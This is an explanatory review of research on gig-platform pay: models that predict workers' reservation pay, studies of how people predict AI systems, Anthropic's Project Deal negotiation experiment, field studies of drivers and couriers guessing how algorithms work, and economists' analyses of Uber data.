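A platform learns whether a driver accepts or refuses each offer, so it doesn't need to simulate the driver for weeks at a time. But a forecast based heavily on past answers could still be slow to reflect a change. A driver who used to accept £9 trips and has since found better work elsewhere would have to refuse several £9 offers before the forecast adjusted.

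Prediction of this kind also takes little computing power. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models, each on a single graphics processor for 3 to 49 hours. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur at predicting new people in familiar experiments. Larger models had a clear advantage only when the experiment was new. Trip offers present much the same decision thousands of times, so a platform probably doesn't need a very large model to predict how drivers will respond.

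### Individuals and crowds

Several recent studies suggest that what someone did in a similar situation is a better guide to their behaviour than personal details such as age or gender. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled experimental records from 208,021 people and tested whether models predicted a person's choices better when the record began with details such as age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. The details made almost no difference, even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

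Large surveys have a similar weakness when researchers use them to predict something new. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a dataset of 2,058 Americans who answered questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Researchers used the answers to build "digital twins", models meant to answer as a particular person would. According to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins correctly predicted 72 per cent of the answers withheld from them, which was 88 per cent of the accuracy people achieved when repeating their own answers. But in entirely new studies with the same people, the twins "largely failed to faithfully mimic human responses".

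*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on tasks that included economic games with choices on a scale from 0 to 100. When the models were given a player's choices from earlier rounds of the same game, the best of them, Claude Opus 5, missed the next choice by 17.7 points on average. When they were given only the player's choices from other games, the lowest error was 24.8 points. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the record of earlier rounds may not account for the whole improvement. Even the smaller error would be costly in setting pay. On the £6 to £16 range in the earlier example, it equals £1.77, which is more than the average gain that drivers kept when the platform sorted them into five bands.

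A model that predicts a crowd well may predict the individuals in it poorly. Centaur came second of the 20 models at reproducing the spread of people's answers but eighteenth at predicting individuals. Huang and colleagues also trained two models on about 650,000 items of behavioural data, which improved the models' forecasts of the crowd by 46 to 63 per cent but their forecasts of individuals by only 4 to 12 per cent. A platform could therefore be very good at finding the best single pay rate, which depends only on the crowd, and still be poor at personalising pay.

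None of these experiments measured the lowest pay a person would accept for real work, and no platform is known to publish how accurately it predicts that figure. A platform's records of each person may be longer than a laboratory's but are noisier, so its forecasts could be better or worse. The experiments therefore show that software can predict people more accurately than simpler methods can, but not how large the errors are on any platform.

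### How well people predict machines

A driver has the opposite problem of predicting what the platform will offer. Binns and colleagues used drivers' own records to test whether past trips could predict pay, but laboratory researchers have mostly asked people to predict how language models will behave.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to prompt one.

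Some of people's inferences were reasonable but wrong. After seeing a model correctly solve a problem about income and saving, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. Llama 2, one of the models in the study, solved the economics problem but got the arithmetic wrong. A person who could solve the economics problem could almost certainly do the arithmetic, but language models sometimes fail at easier tasks than the ones they can do.

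The researchers then compared people's expectations with the actual performance of eight models. They estimated these expectations with a statistical model of the participants' judgements rather than asking new participants. When right and wrong answers counted equally, expectations best matched the performance of GPT-4, the strongest model, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379. The other seven scored between 0.381 and 0.392, so the ranking matters less than the lack of improvement with greater ability. GPT-4's successes made people confident about questions it could not answer. All eight models are now old, and people may have learned more about such systems since.

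The study also found that a small language model, BERT, could predict how people would judge software. After training on the survey, it could identify which pairs of questions would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A system's operator could use such predictions to anticipate where users will trust it too much.

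People may find machines harder to predict than other people even in simple games. In a 2025 study, Binz and colleagues gave Centaur a task from an earlier experiment in which participants predicted the choices of either a person or an artificial agent whose overall statistics matched people's. Centaur correctly predicted about 64 per cent of the human choices but only 35 per cent of the agent's, and the original participants had also predicted people better than the agent. Experience with other people apparently does little to help someone predict an agent that chooses differently, even when its choices look similar on average.

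Explanations might help people predict what a model will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests this by having participants predict a model's answers to follow-up questions with and without the model's own explanation, then comparing their accuracy. An explanation may add nothing if people could already guess the answer, and it may lower accuracy if it misleads them. This test is stricter than asking whether people find an explanation clear or convincing. Researchers could apply it to Uber's published list of the factors in an upfront fare by checking whether drivers who have read the list predict their next offer more accurately.

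### Bargaining through agents of unequal strength

People who can't match a platform's predictions might use their own software to bargain for them. That would help only if the software were good enough, and they might not be able to tell whether it was. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this with 69 of its employees in *Project Deal* (2026). Anthropic notes that most recent economic research on negotiating agents has used imaginary goods, but these employees traded their own belongings.

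Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Agents based on Claude then posted listings, haggled and closed deals with no human involvement. Each employee had $100 to spend. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and honoured the deals from one of them, 186 in total, worth just over $4,000. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, and nobody knew about the difference.

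People with the weaker agent, Haiku, got worse deals than people with Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller obtained $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so each difference was roughly an eighth of the price. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 for the same bicycle when Haiku was.

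Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference, so users could not make up for a weaker model by giving it tougher instructions. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this was because they had set higher asking prices. After allowing for those prices, Anthropic found no significant effect. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less than others.

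The employees mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. These people had seen their results from all four markets before answering, but a driver with one offer on the screen can't make that comparison.

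The participants were volunteers from one company, trading with colleagues in a friendly setting, so the size of the effect may differ in other markets. The experiment also did not measure whether Opus was better at predicting what the other side would accept. Opus may have gained from opening with better prices or conceding less easily. A driver's agent would have less room to do either, because it could not haggle over the fare. It could still track past offers and advise the driver when to wait, which would address the pessimist's mistake in the waiting example.

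## Field studies of how workers try to work out the algorithm

Drivers and couriers use the same app for months and their income depends on understanding it, whereas people in the laboratory studies had to predict a language model from one or two of its answers. Since about 2014, researchers have interviewed these workers, read their online forums and sometimes done the work themselves to learn how workers think the algorithm operates and how those beliefs change what they do.

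### Assignments, ratings and surge

For *Working with Machines* (2015), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers in 13 American cities, nearly all of them part-time, and 12 passengers. They also read 128 posts from drivers' forums. The companies told drivers only the general rule that the closest driver gets the request, so drivers had to work out for themselves why they received requests from far away. One driver refused a request more than ten minutes away, deciding that the system had made a mistake because the map showed three other drivers close to the passenger. Another accepted a pickup 17 miles away, concluding that so few drivers were out that no one was closer.

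A third driver had learned that Lyft searched a wider area for drivers who had been waiting longer, a rule the company had not made public. He switched the app off and on at traffic lights, which kept his area small and spared him distant requests. Other Lyft drivers, who did not know the rule, blamed distant requests on software errors or thought that drivers with higher ratings got the nearby ones. They either refused the distant requests, which lowered their acceptance rate, or made the unprofitable journeys.

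Drivers' forums helped with ratings but much less with ride assignments. A new driver with a rating of 4.63 after 38 rides asked for advice and received about 50 comments within two hours. People who asked such questions often reported later that the tips had worked, though a rating based on so few rides might have recovered anyway. A driver who asked why the app had sent him across the city when other drivers were closer received sympathy but no explanation.

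Many drivers also thought that passengers rated them as they would a film or a restaurant, where perfect scores are rare. But most of the twelve passengers Lee and colleagues interviewed said they were more lenient with drivers than in their other online reviews. Twelve people's accounts of their own habits aren't enough to show who was right, but few studies have checked a workers' theory with the people it was about.

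For *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, Rosenblat and Stark (2016) followed five forums for Uber drivers, most of them apparently American, for nine months. They collected about 1,350 items and interviewed seven drivers. At the time, drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a trip and could not see its destination or fare. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20 per cent of the rest, so the driver got at most $3.20 before paying for fuel. One driver in North Carolina complained of driving 15 minutes to take a passenger half a mile.

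The app also showed drivers a map of areas where high demand had temporarily raised fares. This surge pricing depended on the passenger's location, not the driver's, so a driver could enter an area showing 3.5 times the normal fare and get a request from the next area at 1.5 times. Sometimes so many drivers headed for the same area that the driver shortage ended and the surge disappeared. Experienced drivers told new ones, "Don't chase the surge." Drivers could learn this rule from disappointing trips without knowing how Uber calculated the prices.

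Uber also sent drivers messages predicting high demand, often in the same language it used for surges already under way. One driver complained that business was dead on what Uber had called the biggest night of the year. Uber's support staff replied that the forecast relied on data from previous years and would never be completely accurate. Drivers were therefore right to doubt these messages, but the reply does not show that Uber deliberately exaggerated demand.

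Rosenblat and Stark argue that Uber controls drivers indirectly by withholding information from them. They document well what drivers could not see, but Uber's reasons for hiding it are harder to establish. They acknowledge that hiding a passenger's destination could also stop drivers from refusing passengers based on where those passengers are going. They also warn that people who post on forums may have stronger opinions or more problems than other drivers.

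### Testing a theory on the job

Workers can test a theory if they see the result soon and little else affects it. Amazon's warehouses come closer to meeting these conditions than ride-hailing does. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of research in three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers, and on interviews with 16 people who worked at 16 warehouses in 12 American states. Scanners record how many items each worker handles per hour. New pickers, who fetch items from the shelves, are expected to handle more than 200, and the figure reaches 420 in peak seasons. The system also logs long gaps between scans as "time off task", which can lead to a warning or dismissal.

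New workers often had to guess what the system recorded. One assumed that the computer tracked all her work. Then she moved to a job bringing empty containers to pickers and noticed that nobody scanned her badge. When she asked, her manager told her that managers entered this work by hand.

Other workers learned how the system worked by experimenting, and they could see their rate change on a screen. Pickers whose items were too far apart logged out for five minutes, until the system gave the route to somebody else, then logged back in for what was probably a better one. One worker printed barcodes and scanned them in one place instead of walking back and forth to the shelves. Another, with ten copies of the same book to put away, scanned one copy ten times and then shelved the whole pile. These tricks work because the software measures the time between scans, which is only a proxy for the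 work.

A driver who refuses a trip and then waits 20 minutes can't easily tell whether the refusal caused the wait, since demand, traffic and other drivers also affect it. Some drivers deal with this by comparing the offers on their phones. Michigan Public (2023) describes two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room and recorded what they saw. Uber offered them nearly identical jobs but offered one of them slightly more money.

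The brothers sat side by side, which removed most differences in time and place, but there were other possible reasons why their pay differed. One brother might have qualified for a promotion, or Uber might have been testing prices. At an event reported in Boston University's *Behind the Myth of Gig Work Benefits*, Dubal said that companies constantly run experiments to see which incentives and payments work best. If Uber had put the brothers in different groups at random, their pay could have differed even though the software had inferred nothing about either of them. According to NPR (2023), Uber denies using drivers' personal data to shape their pay, and Lyft says workers can reject jobs that pay too little.

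The brothers could have learned more by repeating the comparison on many days to see whether the same one always got less. One of them could then have refused every low offer for a month while the other carried on as before. That would still have been a test of only two people, whereas Kala tests the same suspicion with more drivers, who differ in how often they refuse.

A correct theory of how the algorithm works can also stop being useful once enough workers act on it. For *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) interviewed 37 managers at food and grocery delivery platforms about workers' attempts to get around the software. The managers noticed these attempts, interpreted them and acted on them, which led Dasgupta and colleagues to ask whether workers unintentionally strengthen the systems they are trying to resist.

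### Freelancers and hidden criteria

Skilled freelancers face a similar problem with the scores that determine whether clients find them. Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, studied one online freelance platform for more than three years through interviews, archives and his own registered account. The platform evaluated freelancers with an algorithm whose criteria they couldn't see. Rahman uses "invisible cage" for a form of control in which workers can't predict the criteria for success or changes to them. Freelancers' reactions depended on their success, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their scores had fallen.

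Rahman's doctoral dissertation, *Invisible cages*, calls some of this behaviour "superstitious reactivity", because people could never verify whether their actions had contributed to their success. For example, a freelancer might start replying to messages faster and rewrite their profile. If their score then rises, they have reason to keep doing both, even if neither made any difference.

In *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, Cameron and Rahman compared a freelance platform with a ride-hailing company, which they called by the pseudonyms FindWork and RideHail. Cameron drove for RideHail in a large American city and conducted 107 interviews with 63 drivers. Rahman used FindWork as both a freelancer and a customer, interviewed 59 freelancers and 18 customers, and studied message records from 200 projects.

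On both platforms, workers had the most freedom to protect their ratings before a job began, because the customer could not yet rate them. Drivers phoned passengers, supposedly to confirm their names, and used the call to find out the destination. If a passenger seemed rude, many cancelled at once, preferring a worse cancellation rate to the risk of a bad rating. Some freelancers would not start work until the customer promised five stars. One freelancer offered a very low price in return for a perfect rating, giving up known income for a benefit that was hard to value.

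These workers assumed that the platforms did not monitor such conversations. They had no safe way to check, since they could have lost their accounts if a customer complained. Once a job had started, customers had more power over the workers, and the workers had fewer ways to protect their scores.

Freelancers who get less work may not be able to tell whether the platform has intervened. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, points out that a worker may become less visible because demand has fallen, clients want something different, the worker's profile has changed or the platform has intervened. Because all four can leave the worker with equally little work, telling them apart would require dated records of how the platform ranked the worker and what work was available at the time.

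### Pay as gambling

*On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* draws on Dubal's fieldwork with American ride-hailing drivers who were organising for better conditions, which Dubal describes as almost a decade of research in Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability*. Drivers often compared their pay to gambling. They hoped to "hit the jackpot" with a high-paying trip, and suspected the app of tricking them by offering just enough rides to stop them going home. Rosenblat and Stark found a similar mood on forums where drivers posted screenshots of high surges, and one driver wrote of waking up dreaming of surges.

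Drivers don't know how likely the algorithm is to offer them good jobs. When the offers get worse, they can't tell whether the algorithm has changed for everyone or only for them.

Dubal's term "algorithmic wage discrimination" refers to any data-driven differences in hourly pay for broadly similar work, including personalised pay for a single trip and differences that arise from decisions about who gets which work. Two drivers could receive the same pay for every trip and still fall under the definition if the software sent one of them more trips. Evidence that hourly pay varies in this way therefore doesn't show that a company estimates the lowest pay each driver would accept. Dubal is more cautious on that point, writing that firms pay workers "perhaps for as little as" the system determines they may accept.

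Dubal distinguishes mistakes in the software from problems with the pay system itself. In 2022 the White House described cameras in delivery vans that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost the drivers a bonus. Dubal identifies the company as Amazon, which contracts with small delivery firms that rely on such bonuses to cover wages and repairs. Correcting the cameras' mistakes would restore some bonuses, but the firms would still depend on variable payments that Amazon controls.

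Workers in India have similar suspicions about bonuses. Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, interviewed 16 gig workers in Bengaluru and the Delhi region and 21 platform executives, business leaders and worker advocates. The second group described a practice of slowing a worker's orders as they approach a bonus threshold, which workers see as an attempt to stop them from reaching it. The report gives no measurements of how long workers waited.

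A company would save money by slowing orders to couriers who are close to a bonus, but orders could also slow for other reasons. A courier who has completed 19 of the 20 deliveries needed for a bonus has probably been working for hours, and the lunch or dinner rush may be ending. Other couriers may be staying out late for the same bonus and competing for the remaining orders. The wait just before a bonus is also the one a courier is most likely to remember. A platform could check by comparing couriers who are one order short with others in the same district at the same hour, but individual couriers don't have the data to do this.

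The Indian workers generally thought people, not software, controlled their orders and pay. They mentioned supervisors, store managers and "a team in Bangalore". Kumar and Narayanan contrast this belief with the software's role in allocating work. But the workers were partly right, because people choose the rules and the bonus levels. One worker said explanations from the companies wouldn't help, because workers wouldn't understand the algorithms and the maths.

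### How uncertainty changes behaviour

Workers who fear a penalty may accept jobs they would otherwise refuse. In Lee and colleagues' study, one driver described heavy pressure to accept requests because missed ones hurt the acceptance rate. The penalties for a low rate were fairly open, and a driver could lose hourly guarantees or even the account. Workers only suspect other penalties, such as the loss of later offers that worried a driver in Binns and colleagues' workshop.

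Suppose a driver would normally refuse any trip below £9, but thinks there is a one in ten chance that refusing will bring a quiet hour costing £15. Refusing then has an expected cost of £1.50, so the driver will accept as little as £7.50, whether or not the platform actually penalises refusals. As with the pessimist in the waiting example, a platform that learns from past answers could then lower its offers.

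Uncertainty can also keep people at work longer. Drivers in Rosenblat and Stark's study who tried to log off saw a message that demand was very high in their area, with a prompt to confirm that they wanted to stop. Some dismissed the message as exaggeration, while others kept driving despite being very tired. Some Indian workers believed that the app gave more work and higher pay to people who worked longer hours, so they had a reason to stay online. Neither study measured how many extra hours people worked as a result.

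Food couriers in China change how they travel because customers watch them on a map. In *When Data Becomes Judgment*, Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 couriers and 23 customers. The app shows customers where the courier is but not why the courier has stopped. A courier waiting for a restaurant to finish cooking appears as a motionless dot, and customers often thought this meant the courier was being lazy or had made a detour to deliver another order.

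Couriers try to look as though they are making progress. One learned to keep his route looking smooth and "always moving forward". Another knew faster shortcuts but often followed the app's route, because the shortcuts went through places with no signal, where he would have disappeared from the customer's map. A third sometimes started with the order that seemed most likely to cause a complaint, even if it was farther away. These choices made deliveries slower, but a complaint could cost a courier money.

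The customers Meng and colleagues interviewed did blame the couriers, so the couriers' theory about them was largely correct. The customers were sometimes right, as one courier admitted that some colleagues took on too many orders. However, some couriers ignored how their trips looked, and some customers distrusted the map. Meng and colleagues caution that strict penalties for complaints may make Chinese couriers more watchful than couriers elsewhere.

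The evidence that workers blame themselves is weaker. Rosenblat and Stark suggest that individual scores encourage drivers to feel personally responsible for keeping their jobs, and describe drivers whose ratings fell although their behaviour had not changed. But many drivers in Lee and colleagues' study blamed drunk or hurried passengers, traffic and navigation errors for low ratings. One driver had stopped worrying about a rating of 4.85 after deciding that ratings contained a lot of error. Low ratings clearly made many drivers anxious, but did not necessarily make them think they had done badly.

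Hidden rules may also make workers trust each other less. One of Kumar and Narayanan's interviewees said that workers often complain that newcomers get more orders and better pay. *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (de Jong, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which workers hesitated to share information about their earnings and methods with people they saw as competitors. This reluctance can leave mistaken beliefs uncorrected.

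De Jong and colleagues surveyed 236 people who do small online tasks, and 227 agreed with at least one of five statements that the researchers consider myths. One was that any two platform workers who put in the same labour and hours on the same task receive equal pay. Another was that gig workers have the flexibility to make a living at convenient hours. That statement is more debatable, so the total overstates how many people were clearly wrong.

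Workers sometimes support each other despite the uncertainty. Drivers on the American forums warned each other about bad passengers and advised beginners. In Delhi, Kumar and Narayanan saw couriers strike over pay cuts, including some whose own pay had not changed.

### Games, autonomy and a milder regime

Many workers like parts of this arrangement. Most drivers in Lee and colleagues' study were satisfied with how much control they had over assignments, and several enjoyed meeting passengers at least as much as earning extra money. One driver who also drove a taxi was less satisfied, because the taxi system let him see all the requests and choose among them. Lee and colleagues suggest that other drivers may not have wanted this control because they had never had it. An Indian electrician told Kumar and Narayanan that he had failed to find customers by approaching them in person. After he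 joined a platform, he could support his family and pay off his debt.

Trying to beat the system can be satisfying. Cheon and Erickson compare the warehouse tricks to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory, where workers competed to exceed their quotas. The game relieved boredom and gave them a sense of achievement, but it also raised the company's output. Many of the Amazon tricks likewise help workers reach the company's targets, but a trick can benefit the worker too. The worker who prints barcodes, for example, walks less.

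Studies of food delivery describe similar trade-offs. Cini argues that Deliveroo couriers' rule-breaking often serves the platform's economic interests. Bonifacio compared couriers with different social and economic resources and found that some worked more strategically than others. But even the strategic couriers mostly optimised their own work, partly in ways the platforms expected and tolerated.

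Some platforms also give workers more freedom than others. *Working with Wolt* (Kusk and Bossen, 2022), a six-month study of couriers for the food delivery platform Wolt, described the platform's approach as "lenient algorithmic management". According to Cheon and Erickson's summary, couriers adjusted their tasks, hours and vehicles to suit themselves, and relied on other couriers to learn how. A Wolt courier interviewed by Haldrup thought most of the loopholes his colleagues found were harmless. He compared the company to a child or teenager that had not yet matured, which suggests he did not expect the loopholes to last.

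More freedom doesn't guarantee good pay. In Notes from Below's *A cycle of struggles in Copenhagen*, a Wolt courier describes working four hours on a summer Friday night without a booked shift and earning 50 kroner (about £6) an hour before tax. Laursen, Nielsen and Dyreborg (2021), in *Young Workers on Digital Labor Platforms*, interviewed 12 young people in Denmark and found a tension between the autonomy platforms promised and the control they exerted, which varied by platform.

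It is unclear how common strict control is. Wang cites a 2026 survey of 3,830 platform workers in 15 EU countries, in which 43 per cent faced a combination of surveillance, competitive incentives and limited freedom in their work. The survey used a convenience sample, so the figure may not hold for platform workers in general.

### The case that the algorithm's power is overstated

Woodcock (2021), in *The Limits of Algorithmic Management*, argues that researchers overestimate platforms' software, partly because they repeat the companies' marketing. He draws mainly on his research with Deliveroo couriers in London. Deliveroo treats its couriers as self-employed and risks legal challenges if it directs them as an employer would, so it relies on targets, nudges and the threat of removing accounts. It employs few managers, which saves money but leaves it with fewer ways to respond when couriers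 strike.

Woodcock also doubts that more data would help workers much. When he and a Deliveroo rider collected data on the rider's work, they found low pay and dangerous conditions, which riders already knew about. He supports giving workers access to their data and accepts that this could help them challenge automated decisions, but he argues that only organised power would change their conditions. *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy* (van Doorn, 2024) also questions whether algorithmic management is the main source of workers' subordination. Van Doorn's five-year project on food couriers and domestic cleaners in Amsterdam, Berlin and New York instead examines how these workers manage risk.

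Woodcock argues convincingly against the claim that software makes workers impossible to organise. His argument applies less to a driver deciding alone whether to take a trip, and he accepts that these methods control workers effectively most of the time. A rider also can't tell from their own data what a platform learns by comparing thousands of riders, or whether it offered someone else more for the same delivery.

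### Intent and pay

Researchers can rarely learn from interviews what a platform intended. Suppose orders really do slow down when a courier is close to a bonus. Managers might have arranged this to save money. Or the software might have learned that couriers close to a bonus will wait patiently, and so send orders first to others who are likely to log off. The slowdown might also be a coincidence. A courier would describe it to an interviewer in much the same way in all three cases. Managers know more about the company's aims, but they have reason to describe them favourably.

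Interviews can't measure how the algorithm affects pay. Drivers know what they earned but seldom what the app offered others, or what they would have earned by refusing a trip. Researchers found many participants through forums, campaigns or chance meetings, so their experiences may not be typical. Lee and colleagues and Rosenblat and Stark also studied drivers who worked under published rates and commissions, before upfront pricing. Dubal's fieldwork shows that drivers find their pay unpredictable, but only trip records from many drivers could show whether pay depends on their past refusals or just on the time and place.

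## What economists found in the platforms' own data

Uber and Lyft have shared some of their records with economists, several of whom worked for Uber. These economists could follow many thousands of drivers through pay changes that the companies made at random or in some places before others. This let them identify the effects of those changes better than interviewers can. But most of their data date from 2014 to 2017, when Uber still paid drivers by the mile and minute.

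### What experience is worth

*The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) examined the earnings of more than a million American Uber drivers. Two of its five authors, Cook and Hall, worked at Uber when an earlier draft circulated. A third, John List, gave both Uber and the University of Chicago as his affiliations, and the other two, Rebecca Diamond and Paul Oyer, were at Stanford.

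Women drivers earned roughly 7 per cent less an hour than men. Three things accounted for the whole gap: men had more experience on the platform, drove in different places and drove faster. Drivers who had completed more than 2,500 trips earned 14 per cent more an hour than those who had completed fewer than 100, partly because they had learned where and when to drive and which trips to refuse or cancel. Caldwell and Oehlsen found in *Monopsony and the Gender Wage Gap* (2018) that, in a sample of Houston drivers, men had completed over 1,700 trips on average and women about 860.

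A driver who earns $20 an hour after 2,500 trips would therefore have earned about $17.50 as a beginner. At 30 trips a week, completing 2,500 trips takes more than a year and a half. The $2.50 difference is roughly what drivers lose per hour by not knowing how the system works. A full explanation from Uber might be worth less than this, because some of what drivers learn is about streets and traffic, or more, because even veterans may not know how Uber assigns trips.

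Experience may matter less where Uber has replaced its old pay formula with dynamic pricing. Among 114 British drivers, Binns and colleagues found no clear difference in years of experience between those whose hourly pay rose after the change and those whose pay fell.

### Reservation pay from a log-in record

An Uber driver can start or stop work at any time, and each decision is evidence of the lowest pay the driver would accept, known as reservation pay. In *The Value of Flexible Work* (2017), Chen, Chevalier and colleagues used these decisions to estimate reservation pay hour by hour for nearly 200,000 American drivers between September 2015 and April 2016. Of the four authors, Emily Oehlsen was an Uber employee, Keith Chen was a former employee who still held stock options, and Judith Chevalier and Peter Rossi declared no material financial ties. Uber could check how the paper represented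 confidential information but could not dispute its findings.

Suppose a driver works in an hour when the expected pay is $15 but stays home in another when it is $25. Other things being equal, the lowest pay the driver would accept was below $15 in the first hour and above $25 in the second. From months of such decisions, the researchers' model could estimate each driver's usual weekly pattern and how far the driver departed from it, for example when a child fell ill or an unexpected bill arrived.

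Chen and colleagues found that drivers who chose their own hours gained more than twice as much from driving as they would have under less flexible arrangements. The gain is pay minus reservation pay, the least a driver would accept. For example, a driver might be paid $20 an hour and be willing to work ten of the week's hours for $12 each, but ten others only for $24 each. If free to choose, the driver works the first ten hours and gains $80. If the job requires all twenty, the driver loses $4 in each of the other ten and gains only $40. Chen and colleagues also estimated that drivers who had to work inflexible hours at the same pay would cut their hours by more than two-thirds.

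The comparison holds hourly pay constant, so it doesn't show that driving for Uber is better than a conventional job that pays more or includes sick leave. Drivers who chose Uber probably also value flexibility more than most workers, as the paper acknowledges. Because this flexibility lets anyone approved to drive log in at any time, pay in a given hour falls to what the most reluctant driver still working will accept.

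Uber has the same log-in records, so it could make the same estimates and improve them by tracking which offers each driver accepts or declines. Under perfect prediction, drivers would lose the gain that Chen and colleagues measured, though Uber could not have taken it through the fare for a single trip while it still used the published formula.

Such estimates can be wrong in ways that matter for pay. Some drivers leave the app on while doing another job, which makes them look willing to work for very little. A driver who stays at home because they wrongly expect a bad evening looks the same as one who would refuse good pay. Chen and colleagues tried different assumptions about what drivers expected to earn, but they couldn't observe those expectations directly in log-in records.

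### Paying drivers more, with and without Lyft

In theory, an employer's power depends on how many hours workers withdraw when pay falls. Sydnee Caldwell and Oehlsen measured the response to the opposite change by offering higher pay to randomly chosen Uber drivers. Caldwell worked under a data agreement between Uber and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Oehlsen had left Uber by then. They state that nobody reviewed the latest version of their paper before release except to check for confidential data.

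In Boston and Houston in 2016 and 2017, the researchers offered drivers a week without Uber's fee. The fee was 20 to 28 per cent of the fare, so drivers who accepted earned 25 to 39 per cent more per trip. Half got the offer in the first week and half in the second, which let the researchers compare drivers with and without it in the same week. About 60 per cent accepted.

Some of these drivers couldn't switch to Lyft, Uber's main rival. Lyft did not operate in Houston between November 2016 and May 2017. In Boston it required a car from 2004 or later, while Uber accepted cars from 2001 onwards. When pay rose by 10 per cent, drivers without access to Lyft worked 8 per cent more hours for Uber, and drivers with access worked 12.8 per cent more. The difference probably came from hours that drivers with access would otherwise have driven for Lyft.

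These estimates were imprecise and partly compared different cities, so the researchers checked them against bonuses that Uber had offered in a single large city. When pay rose by 10 per cent, men who could not drive for Lyft worked 10 per cent more, and men who could worked almost 14 per cent more. Women worked 8 per cent more if they could not drive for Lyft and nearly 12 per cent more if they could. Women here were as ready as men to switch apps, although economists have often suggested that women are less likely to leave an employer, which would give a firm a reason to pay them less.

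The researchers then used these responses to calculate what a profit-maximising employer would pay. If an extra hour of work is worth p to the platform and the elasticity of labour supply is ε, the most profitable single rate is p/(1 + 1/ε). The platform keeps a fraction 1/(1 + ε) of the hour's value, called the markdown. In a revised analysis, *Outside Options and Labor Supply* (2026), Caldwell and Oehlsen found that access to one competing app nearly doubles the elasticity and cuts the implied markdown from 68 per cent to about 50. For an hour worth $30 to the platform, pay would be $9.60 without the competing app and about $15 with it.

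The 68 per cent markdown is what the model predicts a profit-maximising company would choose. Uber's ordinary fee in the two cities was less than half of that. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is too large to ignore. One likely reason for it is that the experiments tested only a single week. A permanent pay cut would give drivers months to find other work, so Uber's power over a longer period is probably weaker than these figures imply. The effect of having a rival is better supported, because it appeared in both the experiments and the bonus data.

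Uber knows the age of every car on its platform, and the comparison also shows how useful that ordinary fact could be. In this model, a company that could set pay individually would earn more by paying less to drivers whose cars were too old for Lyft. Neither version of the study reports that Uber did this.

### Two apps, but seldom at once

A rival platform protects drivers only if they use it. A popular drivers' blog estimated that three-quarters of drivers worked for both Uber and Lyft, but drivers can have both accounts without comparing offers. *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium* used drivers' movements to work out when they were available on each app, and found that they were available on both for less than 5 per cent of their idle time.

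Drivers who rarely run both apps at once don't get the protection on each trip that the rival's £12 offer gave in the earlier example. They can still leave a platform that pays badly over an evening or a week, and Caldwell and Oehlsen measured this kind of switching.

Bonuses can discourage drivers from switching between apps. A driver who needs five more Uber trips for a bonus has a reason to ignore a better fare on Lyft. *Exclusionary effects of incentive schemes* (Ennis, 2026) argues that such schemes can improve service for passengers by keeping more drivers available, but can also reduce drivers' use of multiple apps and hold back competitors. If so, a bonus that raises drivers' pay in the short term could weaken the competition that helps support their pay over time.

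### Why higher fares did not keep hourly earnings up

A higher rate per mile does not always raise hourly pay. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) covers 36 American cities from June 2014 to January 2017, when Uber changed its base fares repeatedly and at different times in different cities. Jonathan Hall and Daniel Knoepfle were Uber employees and shareholders, and John Horton's wife had been both. Their contract gave Uber no right to review the paper before publication.

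After a 10 per cent fare increase, drivers' hourly earnings rose by about 6 per cent in the first week. By the eighth week the gain had shrunk to about 1 per cent. Better pay led drivers to work more hours, while higher prices put off some passengers. With more drivers sharing fewer trips, each spent more time waiting.

Over the whole period, the researchers estimated that a 10 per cent fare increase lowered the average surge multiplier by about 2 per cent and the share of working time spent with passengers by about 7 per cent. Together, these drops roughly offset the increase. A driver who made $40 for each hour with a passenger, and carried passengers half the time, would start at $20 an hour. The fare increase would raise the $40 to $44, lower surge would reduce it to about $43, and the driver would carry passengers only 46.5 per cent of the time, so hourly earnings would be about $20.05.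 The study's direct estimate was a 0.7 per cent increase in hourly earnings, with a margin of error that included zero.

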